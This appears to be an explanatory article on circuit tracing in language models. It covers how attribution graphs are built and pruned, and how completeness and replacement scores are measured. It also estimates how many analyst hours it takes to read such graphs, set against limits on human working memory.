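# Human understanding of large circuit explanations of language models

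## What a circuit explanation is and what its reader has to do

A circuit explanation describes the internal steps by which a language model produced a particular output. It is usually a graph whose nodes represent pieces of the model's internal activity and whose arrows represent the effect of one piece on another. Circuit explanations are part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe in human terms what happens inside a trained neural network. Part of the motive is safety, because a model can reach an answer through steps that never appear in its text, and the people who oversee it may need to know about them.

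In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published the version of the method that several other groups have since rebuilt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the technique, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

### Neurons and features

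A language model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs one new token at a time. It is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information at each position with a large set of artificial neurons that each compute a single number. Both parts add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

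Neurons in a language model are typically polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron is active on several unrelated subjects. An analyst who sees that a neuron is active therefore does not know which of its meanings matters, so trying to understand a model by finding out what each neuron responds to tends to fail. Researchers think one cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

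Researchers have therefore looked for a better unit, the feature, which is a part of a model's internal activity that ideally stands for one concept. To find features, they train a second network, called a dictionary, to rebuild the model's activity from a small number of active units. The dictionary is much wider than the activity it describes, often 32 times or more according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

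Neurons may be more useful units of explanation than this account suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that would reproduce how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects. When they measured neurons at the right point inside the MLP and used a better method of assigning credit, roughly 200 MLP neurons were nearly enough, about as few as with dictionary features. So a single neuron can serve as a feature. But a small circuit can still be hard to read, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

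### The replacement model

A transcoder is a dictionary trained as a substitute for a model's MLP layers. It takes an MLP's input, computes how active each feature is, sets every value below a threshold to zero, and rebuilds the MLP's output as a sum of contributions from the remaining features. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt output, and it penalises feature activity to keep the number of active features low.

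In a per-layer transcoder, a feature contributes only to the MLP output of its own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The rebuilt output of layer ℓ is then

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ),

where a(k) is the list of feature activities at layer k and W(k→ℓ) holds the learned weights with which those features write to layer ℓ.

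Cross-layer transcoders give shorter chains than per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features at layer 1. The shorter chain is easier to read, but if the original model does build up its Copenhagen signal layer by layer, the reader will not see that process.

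Replacing a model's MLP layers with transcoders produces the replacement model, which only roughly copies the original when run by itself. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement built with the largest cross-layer transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore add back any difference between the transcoder's output and the true MLP output as an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation denominators (which the model uses to rescale its activity) at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original's exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way inside.

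Freezing also helps make the effects of one feature on another linear, so an analyst can split a feature's input into exact shares. In an ordinary transformer, doubling the strength of an internal signal may not double its later effects, because the signal can also shift the attention patterns, change the rescaling and push neurons through their nonlinear response. The transcoder bypasses the neurons, and freezing holds the attention patterns and rescaling denominators constant, which leaves only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers between one feature and the next.

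### Nodes and edges

The result is an attribution graph, with four kinds of node:

- feature nodes, one for each active feature at each token position
- token nodes, for the tokens of the prompt
- error nodes, for the part of a layer's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce
- output nodes, for the candidate next tokens.

An edge runs from a source node to a feature or output node that comes later in the computation. For a source feature s and a target t, its weight is

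A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active the source is on this prompt and w(s→t) is the fixed strength of the connection. Suppose a feature for Dallas has activity 5 and connects to a feature for Texas with strength 0.4. The edge weighs 2. If a feature for "state" adds 0.5 and an error node takes away 0.3, and nothing else feeds in, the Texas feature receives 2.2. Its input is the sum of its incoming edges, and if that sum passes the feature's threshold, the feature is active. A negative edge means that the source held the target down.

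Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Ameisen and colleagues write that they "pop out of nowhere", and an analyst who traces a path back to one has to stop there. Sometimes this ruins the whole explanation. The same researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out where the refusal came from.

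The frozen attention patterns leave another gap. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model completes it with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Researchers have since proposed extensions that also trace attention.

One graph explains one output token on one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare these graphs to "execution traces" in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review from five organisations. A graph can show an analyst how the model added 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

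### From Dallas to Austin

The standard example is the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence in training.

Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut that bypasses it. Some features in the graph respond to Dallas and others to Texas. A third set, which they labelled "say Austin", raises the probability of the output "Austin". The Dallas features activate the Texas features, which feed the "say Austin" features. A parallel branch starts at the word "capital" and runs through features that promote the names of capitals in general. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report the same combination in Gemma-2-2B,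 a small open model from Google, with one path through Texas and others straight from Dallas to Austin.

All this describes the replacement model. To learn whether the original model works the same way, researchers use steering, which means changing the activity of chosen features while the original runs and observing the effect. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Texas features weakened while the general "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it answer with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

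Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap on Gemma-2-2B and published the probabilities. Before steering, "Austin" had a probability of 0.441. After they multiplied the activity of the Texas features by −4 and that of the California features by 10, "Sacramento" rose to 0.303 and "Austin" fell to 0.087. The remaining probability of "Austin" might come from the direct path or equally from Texas features that the analysts had not included in their group. The experiment does not distinguish between these two sources.

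Other steering results on the same question support the same conclusion. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, a post on the blog of the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, Lin (2025) suppressed the "capital" step and the model answered "Texas". When he suppressed the "Texas" step, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin calls this strong evidence but not proof. That seems right, because the results show that a representation of the state affects the answer, but not how much other factors affect it.

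Middle steps like Texas also appear in graphs for questions other than the Dallas one. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) wrote 100 questions of this type, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country, and had a language model sort the features of each Gemma-2-2B graph into groups. In 97 cases, the language model produced a group for the middle step. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying the group raised it.

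The Dallas example is still a favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published case studies come from that quarter.

### What the analyst does

Software computes the graph and prunes it by removing the least influential nodes and edges. A person then has to read what remains. Analysts differ in their habits and often go back and forth, but the work roughly follows this order.

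1. **Trace back from the output.** The analyst starts at the output token, looks at the strongest edges into it, and follows them to the nodes behind. In the interface that Hanna and colleagues describe, a click on a node brings up the nodes that contribute most to it.
2. **Inspect each feature's examples.** For each feature on the way, the analyst reads snippets of text on which the feature was most active, with the tokens it promotes or suppresses in the output.
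3. **Label.** The analyst gives the feature a short description in words. Features that respond to a particular word, common in early layers, and features that promote a particular output, common in late ones, are the easiest. Those in the middle are more abstract, and there the analyst may also need to look at a feature's neighbours in the graph.
4. **Group.** Features that play a similar role on the prompt go together into a supernode, which the analyst then treats as one node. In the saved Gemma graph of Hanna and colleagues, the supernode "Texas" holds six features, all at the token "Dallas" and spread from layer 4 to layer 20.
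5. **Form a hypothesis.** It should be specific enough to fail, for example that the model reaches Austin by way of Texas, so that replacing Texas with California will change the answer to Sacramento.
6. **Test it by steering the original model.**

The analyst uses judgement in all of these steps, but more in some than in others. In tracing, the analyst decides which branches to follow and when to stop. Labelling and grouping depend almost entirely on judgement, and Hanna and colleagues call both "highly manual". The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, whose author had worked through the Dallas graph by hand, describes the grouping as intuitive at first and then refined by trial and error.

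The Llama version of the Dallas circuit shows how much the analyst's choices can shape the result. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons automatically, then picked out 23 by hand because their descriptions were particularly meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups that match the categories in Anthropic's graph. The researchers find this match striking because both the model and the type of unit were different. But they knew the categories beforehand, and they left out the other 234 neurons. Their steering results are stronger evidence, since steering changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, reports that the complete circuit for this question also contains many weak groups with labels about other states and their capitals, which hardly affect the output.

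Steering is the main safeguard against readers finding what they expected, but someone still has to choose how strongly to steer, at which layers, and what counts as agreement with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues picked, for each group in their first worked example, the range of layers at which suppression had the largest effect on the output. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured any effect, which removes one way of fitting the explanation to the result. They also warn that some agreement is automatic, because their technique makes the effects on features before a chosen layer match the graph's direct edges whatever the original model does. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

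The finished Dallas diagram is easy to follow, with about half a dozen groups and a few arrows, but an analyst made it by setting aside nearly everything else in the graph. Even for short prompts and simple tasks, a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which Ameisen and colleagues call "too much information to interpret all at once". The question is whether a graph too large for a person to take in still works as an explanation, and whether its reader can claim to understand the model.

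## How large the graphs are and what pruning removes

The size of an attribution graph depends on how many features are active at each token position and how long the prompt is. Ameisen and colleagues found on the order of a hundred active features per position, so a ten-token prompt would give about 1,000 feature nodes.

The number of possible edges grows faster than the number of nodes, roughly with the square of the prompt's length, because a feature can receive an edge from any feature in an earlier layer at the same position or an earlier one. A thousand feature nodes allow at most about 500,000 edges between them, and 2,000 nodes allow about 2 million. Ameisen and colleagues likewise report that edges can run into the millions even for short prompts. A document of 1,000 tokens would give about 100,000 feature nodes and up to 5 billion edges. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues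 list graphs for thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens as an open problem.

Long prompts are also a problem for the software, which needs a separate calculation for every node whose inputs it traces. Hanna and colleagues warn that the table of edges becomes "prohibitively large", and their library stops at 7,500 features by default. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can avoid computing the full graph by working backwards from the output. The software traces the inputs of the most influential nodes found so far, and repeats this until it reaches a set number of nodes.

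Published sizes therefore often describe graphs that software has already pruned. Birardi and Paulo (2026) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that a short factual prompt on Gemma-2-2B routinely gives 600 to 5,000 features. They generated their graphs with a pruning threshold of 0.8 and a cap of 5,000 features, so the top of their range is the cap. Their graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features at the cut-off they used.

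Even an unpruned graph shows only active features by default, so it omits features that matter because something switched them off. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin, and found "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that the model suppresses when it recognises a name. To explain why the model made up an answer about a person, an analyst needs to know why those features were inactive.

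### How pruning ranks the nodes

Pruning a graph requires a number for how much each node affects the output, including through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues compute it as follows.

1. **Drop the signs.** Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. **Normalise.** Divide each edge by the total of all edges into the same target, so that every node's inputs sum to 1. The results form a matrix A, in which the entry for target t and source s is the share of t's input that comes from s.
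3. **Add up all paths.** Compute B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. A² holds the summed strength of all two-step paths, A³ of all three-step paths, and so on.
4. **Find each node's influence on the output.** This is the node's entry in the output token's row of B. If the graph has several candidate tokens, take the average, weighted by their probabilities.
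5. **Rank and cut.** Sort the nodes by influence and keep those at the top until their combined share reaches the threshold, which is 0.8 by default.

The Texas feature from the earlier example received 2 from Dallas, 0.5 from "state" and −0.3 from an error node. The absolute values add up to 2.8, so the three shares are 0.71, 0.18 and 0.11. The error node lowered the Texas feature's activation, but its 0.11 share counts in the ranking just as a positive contribution would. Two features with large and opposite effects on the output can therefore both rank high even if their effects cancel out. Ignoring signs seems right for someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer, as long as they don't read influence as support for the answer.

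An earlier method, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), followed individual paths back from a target and kept only the strongest few at each step. That can miss a node that acts through many weak paths, whereas the matrix B includes all paths. Some evidence also supports ranking by influence. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn on 20 prompts, the feature's influence predicted the change in the model's output better than its activity or its direct edge to the output did.

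### A small example

Suppose three features feed the output with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and a token feeds it directly with weight 0.1. The token is also the only input to each feature. The weights into the output already sum to 1, so normalising doesn't change them, but it sets the weight of each edge from the token to a feature to 1.

The features reach the output only by their direct edges, so their influence is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The token's influence is its direct edge plus the three paths through the features:

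0.1 + (1 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.3) + (1 × 0.1) = 1.

If we now rank the features alone, their influence adds up to 0.9, so their shares are 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, and the running total is 0.56, then 0.89, then 1. The first two features together pass 0.8, so pruning drops the third, which has weight 0.1.

Sources state the exact rule differently. Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode keeps a node only if the running total, including that node, is at or below the threshold. Taken literally, it would drop the second feature as well, because that feature takes the total from 0.56 to 0.89. The documentation of Hanna and colleagues' library requires cumulative influence at or above the threshold, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes the result as the smallest subgraph that retains 80% of node influence. Read this way, the rule drops only the third feature. The two versions differ by about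 one node, which matters little in a graph with hundreds of nodes.

After pruning the nodes, the software prunes the edges. It scores each edge by multiplying the edge's share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and by default it keeps the edges that make up 98% of the total score. With the default node and edge thresholds, Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. They call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph a manageable size. Birardi and Paulo set the edge threshold at 85%, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* uses 95%, so the number of edges in a published graph depends partly on its settings.

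### Measuring what is left

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph still explains. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from explained nodes (features and tokens) rather than errors, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score measures how much of the influence from the input tokens to the output passes through explained nodes at every step.

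Completeness and the replacement score diverge in long chains. Suppose every node in a chain gets 10% of its input from errors. Completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is, but the replacement score loses a tenth at every step, so it is 0.73 after three steps and 0.53 after six. Completeness is therefore the better guide to whether the nodes in view are mostly accounted for, and the replacement score is the better guide to whether the graph has the full route from prompt to answer.

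When software scores a pruned graph, it counts the removed nodes as errors. Lindsey and colleagues move each removed feature's contribution into the error node at the same layer and position. In the small example, the third feature's contribution of 0.1 becomes error, so the replacement score falls from 1 to 0.9. Completeness falls only to 0.94 because the two surviving features still have fully explained inputs.

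Ameisen and colleagues show the effect on a real graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which their 18-layer research model completes with "SG".

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Early pruning reduces completeness less than later pruning does. Going from 236 nodes to 137 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04, while going from 55 to 27 removes only 28 and lowers it by 0.12. A graph of 27 nodes is much easier to read than one of 236, but 42% of the input to its nodes, weighted by influence, comes from outside the explained part, compared with 13% in the largest of the four graphs. So most of what looks unexplained in the smallest graph is probably material that the transcoder had explained and pruning removed.

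A reader of the 27-node graph can't tell whether an input from outside the graph is a real error, for which nobody has an explanation, or a feature with an obvious meaning that fell just below the cut. The reader also can't conclude that a concept played no part just because no node represents it. Twenty weak features for the same concept may matter a good deal together even if each one falls below the threshold. Features are ranked for a single output token, so one that is active now but affects only a later word will rank near the bottom.

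Analysts usually cut further by hand, often without scoring the result. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score their final diagrams, because these leave out parts that are "boring" but necessary, such as features that register that the prompt is a maths problem. Birardi and Paulo do score a hand-made subgraph of the Dallas prompt on the Neuronpedia platform. It has 21 features in five groups, with a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. That replacement score means that 70% of the influence on the answer passes at some point through something outside the subgraph. Their automatic method reached 0.83 and 0.53, but it kept 458 features, more than twenty times as many, which the reader sees sorted into eight groups.

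### Other ways to get a smaller graph

The choice of transcoder affects the graph before any pruning. On a prompt with an analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path from token to output of 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read, and a missing feature is less likely to stop the analyst from tracing them further back.

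Shorter paths also improve the replacement score. On another prompt, which ends in "telephone", cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Errors can enter at more points in a longer chain, which would explain why only the replacement score differs so much. Lindsey and colleagues also found cross-layer transcoders generally better on GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI, even with the same number of parameters, although they describe the per-layer results as not dramatically worse. As with the Copenhagen features, the drawback of cross-layer transcoders is that they hide steps the original model may take one layer at a time.

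Training the transcoder to activate fewer features also makes the graph smaller. Lindsey and colleagues trained transcoders to different levels of sparsity and pruned their graphs by different amounts. For a given final size, an intermediate mix of sparsity and pruning gave the best replacement score. They suggest training with about five to ten times as many active features as the analyst finally wants and pruning the rest, for example from 100 to 200 features per token down to 20. They don't explain why this works, but one plausible reason is that pruning, unlike training, can take account of the output being explained.

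Merging nodes across positions can also make graphs smaller. *DifFRACT* (2026) merges each feature's appearances at different positions in an image-generating diffusion model. The graphs had a median of 10,356 nodes, and merging cut this to between about 900 and 1,000. But the merged graph still had 270,000 to 410,000 edges before pruning, and opposite effects at different positions can cancel out inside a merged node. For a language model, merging would also make it harder to see whether a Texas feature was active at "Dallas" or at the last word, which is part of what an analyst wants to know.

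Arora and colleagues took the more radical option of building the graph from the model's own neurons, without a transcoder. They studied verb agreement, where the model has to choose between "are" and "is" after a subject like "The parents". They ranked the neurons by their effect on that choice across 300 pairs of sentences and checked the result on 40 new pairs. In one test they left the top neurons unchanged and set all the others to their average activity, to see whether the model still preferred the right verb. In the other they set only the top neurons to their average activity, to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons gave near-perfect results on both tests.

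Most of the reduction in circuit size came from measuring neurons' individual values before the MLP mixes them into its output. Earlier comparisons had used the mixed output, and circuits built from the individual values were about 100 times smaller. These circuits also need no error nodes to account for what a transcoder fails to reproduce, because neurons are part of the original model.

Arora and colleagues found that neurons can do about as well as dictionary features, whereas Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and ease of interpretation. The difference may come partly from how they selected neurons. Ameisen and colleagues chose the most active ones, which may have little to do with the answer, while Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues also compared neurons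 with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity without replacing its computation, rather than with cross-layer transcoders. Their 200 neurons cover a simple grammatical choice over many similar sentences, so that number isn't directly comparable to the 55 nodes of the acronym graph. Their result does remove one argument against neurons, that neuron circuits must be much larger.

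## How many hours an analyst needs

After software prunes a graph, a person still has to read it. Published figures for how long this takes range from ten minutes to a few hours. All are practitioners' estimates rather than measurements, and they originate from a small group of researchers.

### Where the figures come from

Anthropic published the earliest estimates on 27 March 2025. In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that a trained analyst can identify the key mechanisms of a graph in under ten minutes, and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's blog post for a wider audience, gave "a few hours of human effort" for prompts of only tens of words.

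The estimates probably differ because they cover different amounts of work. Lindsey and colleagues' estimate of one to two hours applies only when the method works, and it excludes the steering experiments, which they say can take more time. The blog post doesn't say what its figure includes, but a few hours would be about right for a reading plus some testing.

Later papers repeat these numbers, sometimes with a changed meaning. Patel and colleagues, crediting Lindsey and colleagues, write that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours, but the original figure was for getting a clear overall picture, which is less than a full annotation. Birardi and Paulo write that manual reading takes an experienced analyst around two hours per prompt, citing a Neuronpedia video panel with Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen, Tom McGrath and Neel Nanda. Lindsey and Ameisen led the two Anthropic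 papers, so the panel's figure is weak independent confirmation. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* takes its two-hour figure from the same panel.

None of these figures comes from a timed study. In the joint review of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues listed as an open question how to measure the time from noticing a new behaviour to having a correct, validated hypothesis about it. The 2026 papers by Patel and colleagues and by Birardi and Paulo still relied on the 2025 estimates. So nobody knows how much the time varies between graphs or analysts, or whether faster readers are more accurate.

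### What two hours of reading covers

If an analyst finds the key mechanisms in ten minutes, most of the remaining time presumably goes into labelling and grouping. Patel and colleagues single out grouping as the labour-intensive step. Computing the graph adds little time, since Birardi and Paulo's whole automatic pipeline, which also groups the graph's features, takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single graphics processor.

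Two hours are not enough to read everything in a pruned graph. Patel and colleagues examined 15 graphs that people had annotated by hand for the circuit-tracing library of Hanna and colleagues. On average, the annotators had placed about 34 features in six or seven groups. At the pruning threshold that Patel and colleagues used for the comparison, a graph has about 585 features. In two hours, an analyst could spend about 12 seconds on each of the 585 features, or three and a half minutes on each of 34, which is a more realistic time for reading text examples and checking neighbours. Nobody timed these annotators, but a two-hour reading probably covers a small selection of the graph, perhaps one feature in seventeen.

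Some features take minutes to interpret because their text examples can mislead. In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues found a late feature that is typically active just before the word "Austin" but lowers the probability of "Austin". An analyst who looked only at the examples might label it "say Austin", the opposite of what it does. Another feature in the same graph responds to law and government in Texas. The legal part hardly matters when the model is naming a capital, though it may matter a great deal on another prompt. The analyst therefore has to check each label against the prompt and the feature's effect on the output, as well as the examples.

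The estimates also assume an experienced reader. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface is fairly complex and takes some time to learn. The theory may be easier. In an interview for Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, Ameisen said that the field has few abstractions to master compared with others, and that someone who understands features and dictionary learning already knows much of what they need. It is less clear how many graphs a beginner has to read to reach the two-hour pace. The LessWrong post describes several days of annotating printed feature activations for the Dallas graph by hand, even though that graph is one of the best understood in the field. The work also involved developing a new method, so the comparison is loose.

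### From a reading to a tested claim

Failed readings also take time. At Lindsey and colleagues' success rate of about one in four, an analyst would need four attempts on average to get one satisfying insight, or eight hours at two hours per attempt. If the analyst recognised each failure after half an hour, the three failures would take an hour and a half and the success two hours, for a total of three and a half hours.

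Either total could be right, because Lindsey and colleagues don't report how long they spent on the failures. Some failures must have been obvious early, such as those where error nodes covered the important words. Other graphs may look sensible until a steering experiment contradicts them. The success rate is also an impression, which the researchers call difficult to quantify precisely. It applies to prompts they chose because they wanted to study them.

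Prompts that weren't chosen for a reason may yield less insight. Patel and colleagues computed graphs for 1,000 short snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model annotate the graphs and rate how interesting they were, and used the ratings to select ten to read. They found two of the ten interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text hadn't mentioned water. Finding a graph interesting is a different standard from getting a satisfying insight from it, and the 990 unread graphs may contain other good examples. Still, reading all 1,000 by hand at two hours each would take an analyst 2,000 hours, and most of the graphs might show nothing surprising.

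Testing a successful reading of one graph often requires reading a second. Before Lindsey and colleagues could swap the Texas features for California ones, they had to repeat the labelling and grouping on the graph for the Oakland prompt. The second reading is probably faster because the analyst knows what to look for, but it still adds to the total time.

Steering can take several tries. For swaps between US states, authors, products and painters, Birardi and Paulo started with a default multiplier of 20 for the features they wanted to strengthen. When a swap failed, they searched for a better value. The strengths that worked clustered around 2.4 and 6.9, and stronger steering sometimes disrupted the text. Software can run this search, but a person has to decide which groups to steer and which outcomes would count against the hypothesis.

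A working day seems a reasonable guess for one tested claim, including the failures, the second graph and the experiments. That is fast for research. Lindsey and colleagues describe one to two hours of reading as drastically less work than starting a project from scratch. The alternative they have in mind is to guess a mechanism, design an experiment to test it, and start again if the guess is wrong, so each wrong guess adds another round of work. In their study of rhyming poems, their first guess was that the model chose its rhyme at the end of the line. The graph showed that this was wrong, because features for candidate rhymes were active before the line began.

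### From one prompt to a behaviour

A tested claim about one poem doesn't show how the model writes poems in general. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They could not tell whether the model had not planned in the other half or the transcoder had missed the features.

An analyst must read many graphs to estimate even roughly how common a mechanism such as planning is. Suppose an analyst reads graphs for 50 randomly chosen poems, at two hours each, and finds planning in 25. The reading takes 100 hours, and the 95% margin of error is still about ±14 percentage points. To halve the margin, the analyst would need four times as many poems, or 400 hours. With either sample, the analyst still would not know what happened in the poems without planning features.

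An analyst should need less time for a prompt similar to one already studied, because labels can be reused. The LessWrong post reports that about 64% of features carried over between prompts with the same structure and different names, with 80–92% overlap in early layers but only 0–50% in late ones. The analyst would therefore have to label most of the late features from scratch, and also check the reused labels, since a feature's role can change with the prompt. The author had not tested paraphrases or other changes in wording.

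Reading more graphs does not necessarily lead to a general explanation, either. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues give the example of addition. Other researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs for the same task show features that work like entries in a lookup table, each for certain combinations of inputs. An analyst could read hundreds of these graphs and compile a good table without discovering the helix, because the transcoder has already split it into separate features.

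### How much a team could cover

Producing graphs is much faster than reading them. In late May 2025, Anthropic released tools that let anyone generate graphs for several open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). By August, users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, according to the joint review. The table shows how long one person would take to read that many, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours (50 weeks of 40 hours).

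| Reading task | Graphs | At one hour each | At two hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions about capitals | 100 | 100 hours | 200 hours |
| Every token of a 1,000-token answer | 1,000 | 1,000 hours, or half a working year | 2,000 hours, or one working year |
| Graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025 | 7,000 | 7,000 hours, or 3.5 working years | 14,000 hours, or seven working years |

The 1,000-token answer is a better example than the graphs on Neuronpedia, which nobody needs to read in full because many are probably experiments by curious users. An answer of that length is ordinary for a current model, and fully explaining how the model wrote it would take a graph for every token. If the success rate of one in four held here too, the analyst would finish the year with satisfying explanations for about 250 of the tokens.

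That estimate of a year could be too high, because graphs for neighbouring tokens share many features and some tokens, such as the second half of a name, hardly need explaining. It could also be too low, because the two-hour estimate comes from prompts of tens of words. By the end of a 1,000-token answer, each new token depends on about a thousand earlier ones, so its graph would be far larger. Anthropic said in March 2025 that reaching thousands of words would require improving both the method and how people make sense of its results, perhaps with help from AI. An overseer could reduce the hours by having a language model annotate the graphs, which costs at most about 60 cents per graph with Patel and colleagues' method, or by reading only a sample of tokens.

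Seven analysts could in principle read the 7,000 graphs in one year, but their results can be combined only if they label and group features in the same way. Suppose one analyst puts features for Oklahoma and Louisiana into the Texas group, because they all point to the same region on the Dallas prompt, and another keeps them separate. The two would give different answers about how strongly the model relies on a Texas step in the same graph. Across thousands of graphs, it would be hard to know whether a difference came from the model or from the analysts.

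Steering experiments may not show which analyst is right. Birardi and Paulo compared the hand-made grouping of 21 features from the Dallas graph with their own much larger automatic grouping. They used each to push the model towards "Austin" on questions about the other 49 states. The hand-made groups worked for 38 states and the automatic ones for 40, while random features never worked. The two groupings were very different but did about equally well, so a team would need some other rule for choosing between them.

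To measure how much its analysts agree, the team would need a second analyst to read some of the graphs. Rereading one graph in ten would add 1,400 hours to the 14,000, not counting the time spent discussing disagreements and regrouping graphs. A team would finish sooner than one consistent reader but spend more hours in total.

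## What limits people who read large diagrams, and what interfaces do about it

Graphs take hours to read partly because nobody can take in hundreds of nodes at once. People reason with working memory, which holds a small amount of information while they use it. An analyst tracing a path back from "Austin" has to use it to keep track of the nodes already visited, the node on screen and the current hypothesis.

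Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory. Some of it comes from the material, since a mechanism with many interacting parts is hard to think about however well it is drawn. The rest comes from the presentation, such as tangled edges or labels that the reader has to look up elsewhere, and this is the part that an interface can reduce most.

### How much people can hold in mind

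The psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed the evidence on working memory in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) and concluded that adults hold three to five chunks on average, with individuals ranging from two to six. George Miller meant his better-known 1956 estimate, "seven, plus or minus two", as a rough figure. A chunk is a set of items strongly associated with one another and weakly with everything else in mind. Someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the letters "fbicbsibmirs" can hold them as four chunks instead of twelve.

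In a 1960 experiment, one of those behind the estimate, George Sperling flashed 12 letters in three rows of four, usually for a twentieth of a second, and then sounded a tone to tell participants which row to report. When the tone came a second later, they remembered about 1.3 letters from the row. They didn't know in advance which row they would have to report, so they must have retained about 1.3 letters from each, or 3.9 in all. They also reported about four letters when they tried to recall the whole display.

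In a 1997 experiment by Luck and Vogel, participants saw one to 12 coloured squares for a tenth of a second. After a short blank, they saw the squares again and judged whether one had changed colour. They were almost perfect with up to three squares, slightly worse with four and much worse with more. In a similar test with bars that varied in size, orientation, colour and whether they had a gap, participants remembered all four properties as easily as one. The limit seems to be on the number of objects, regardless of how much detail each one has.

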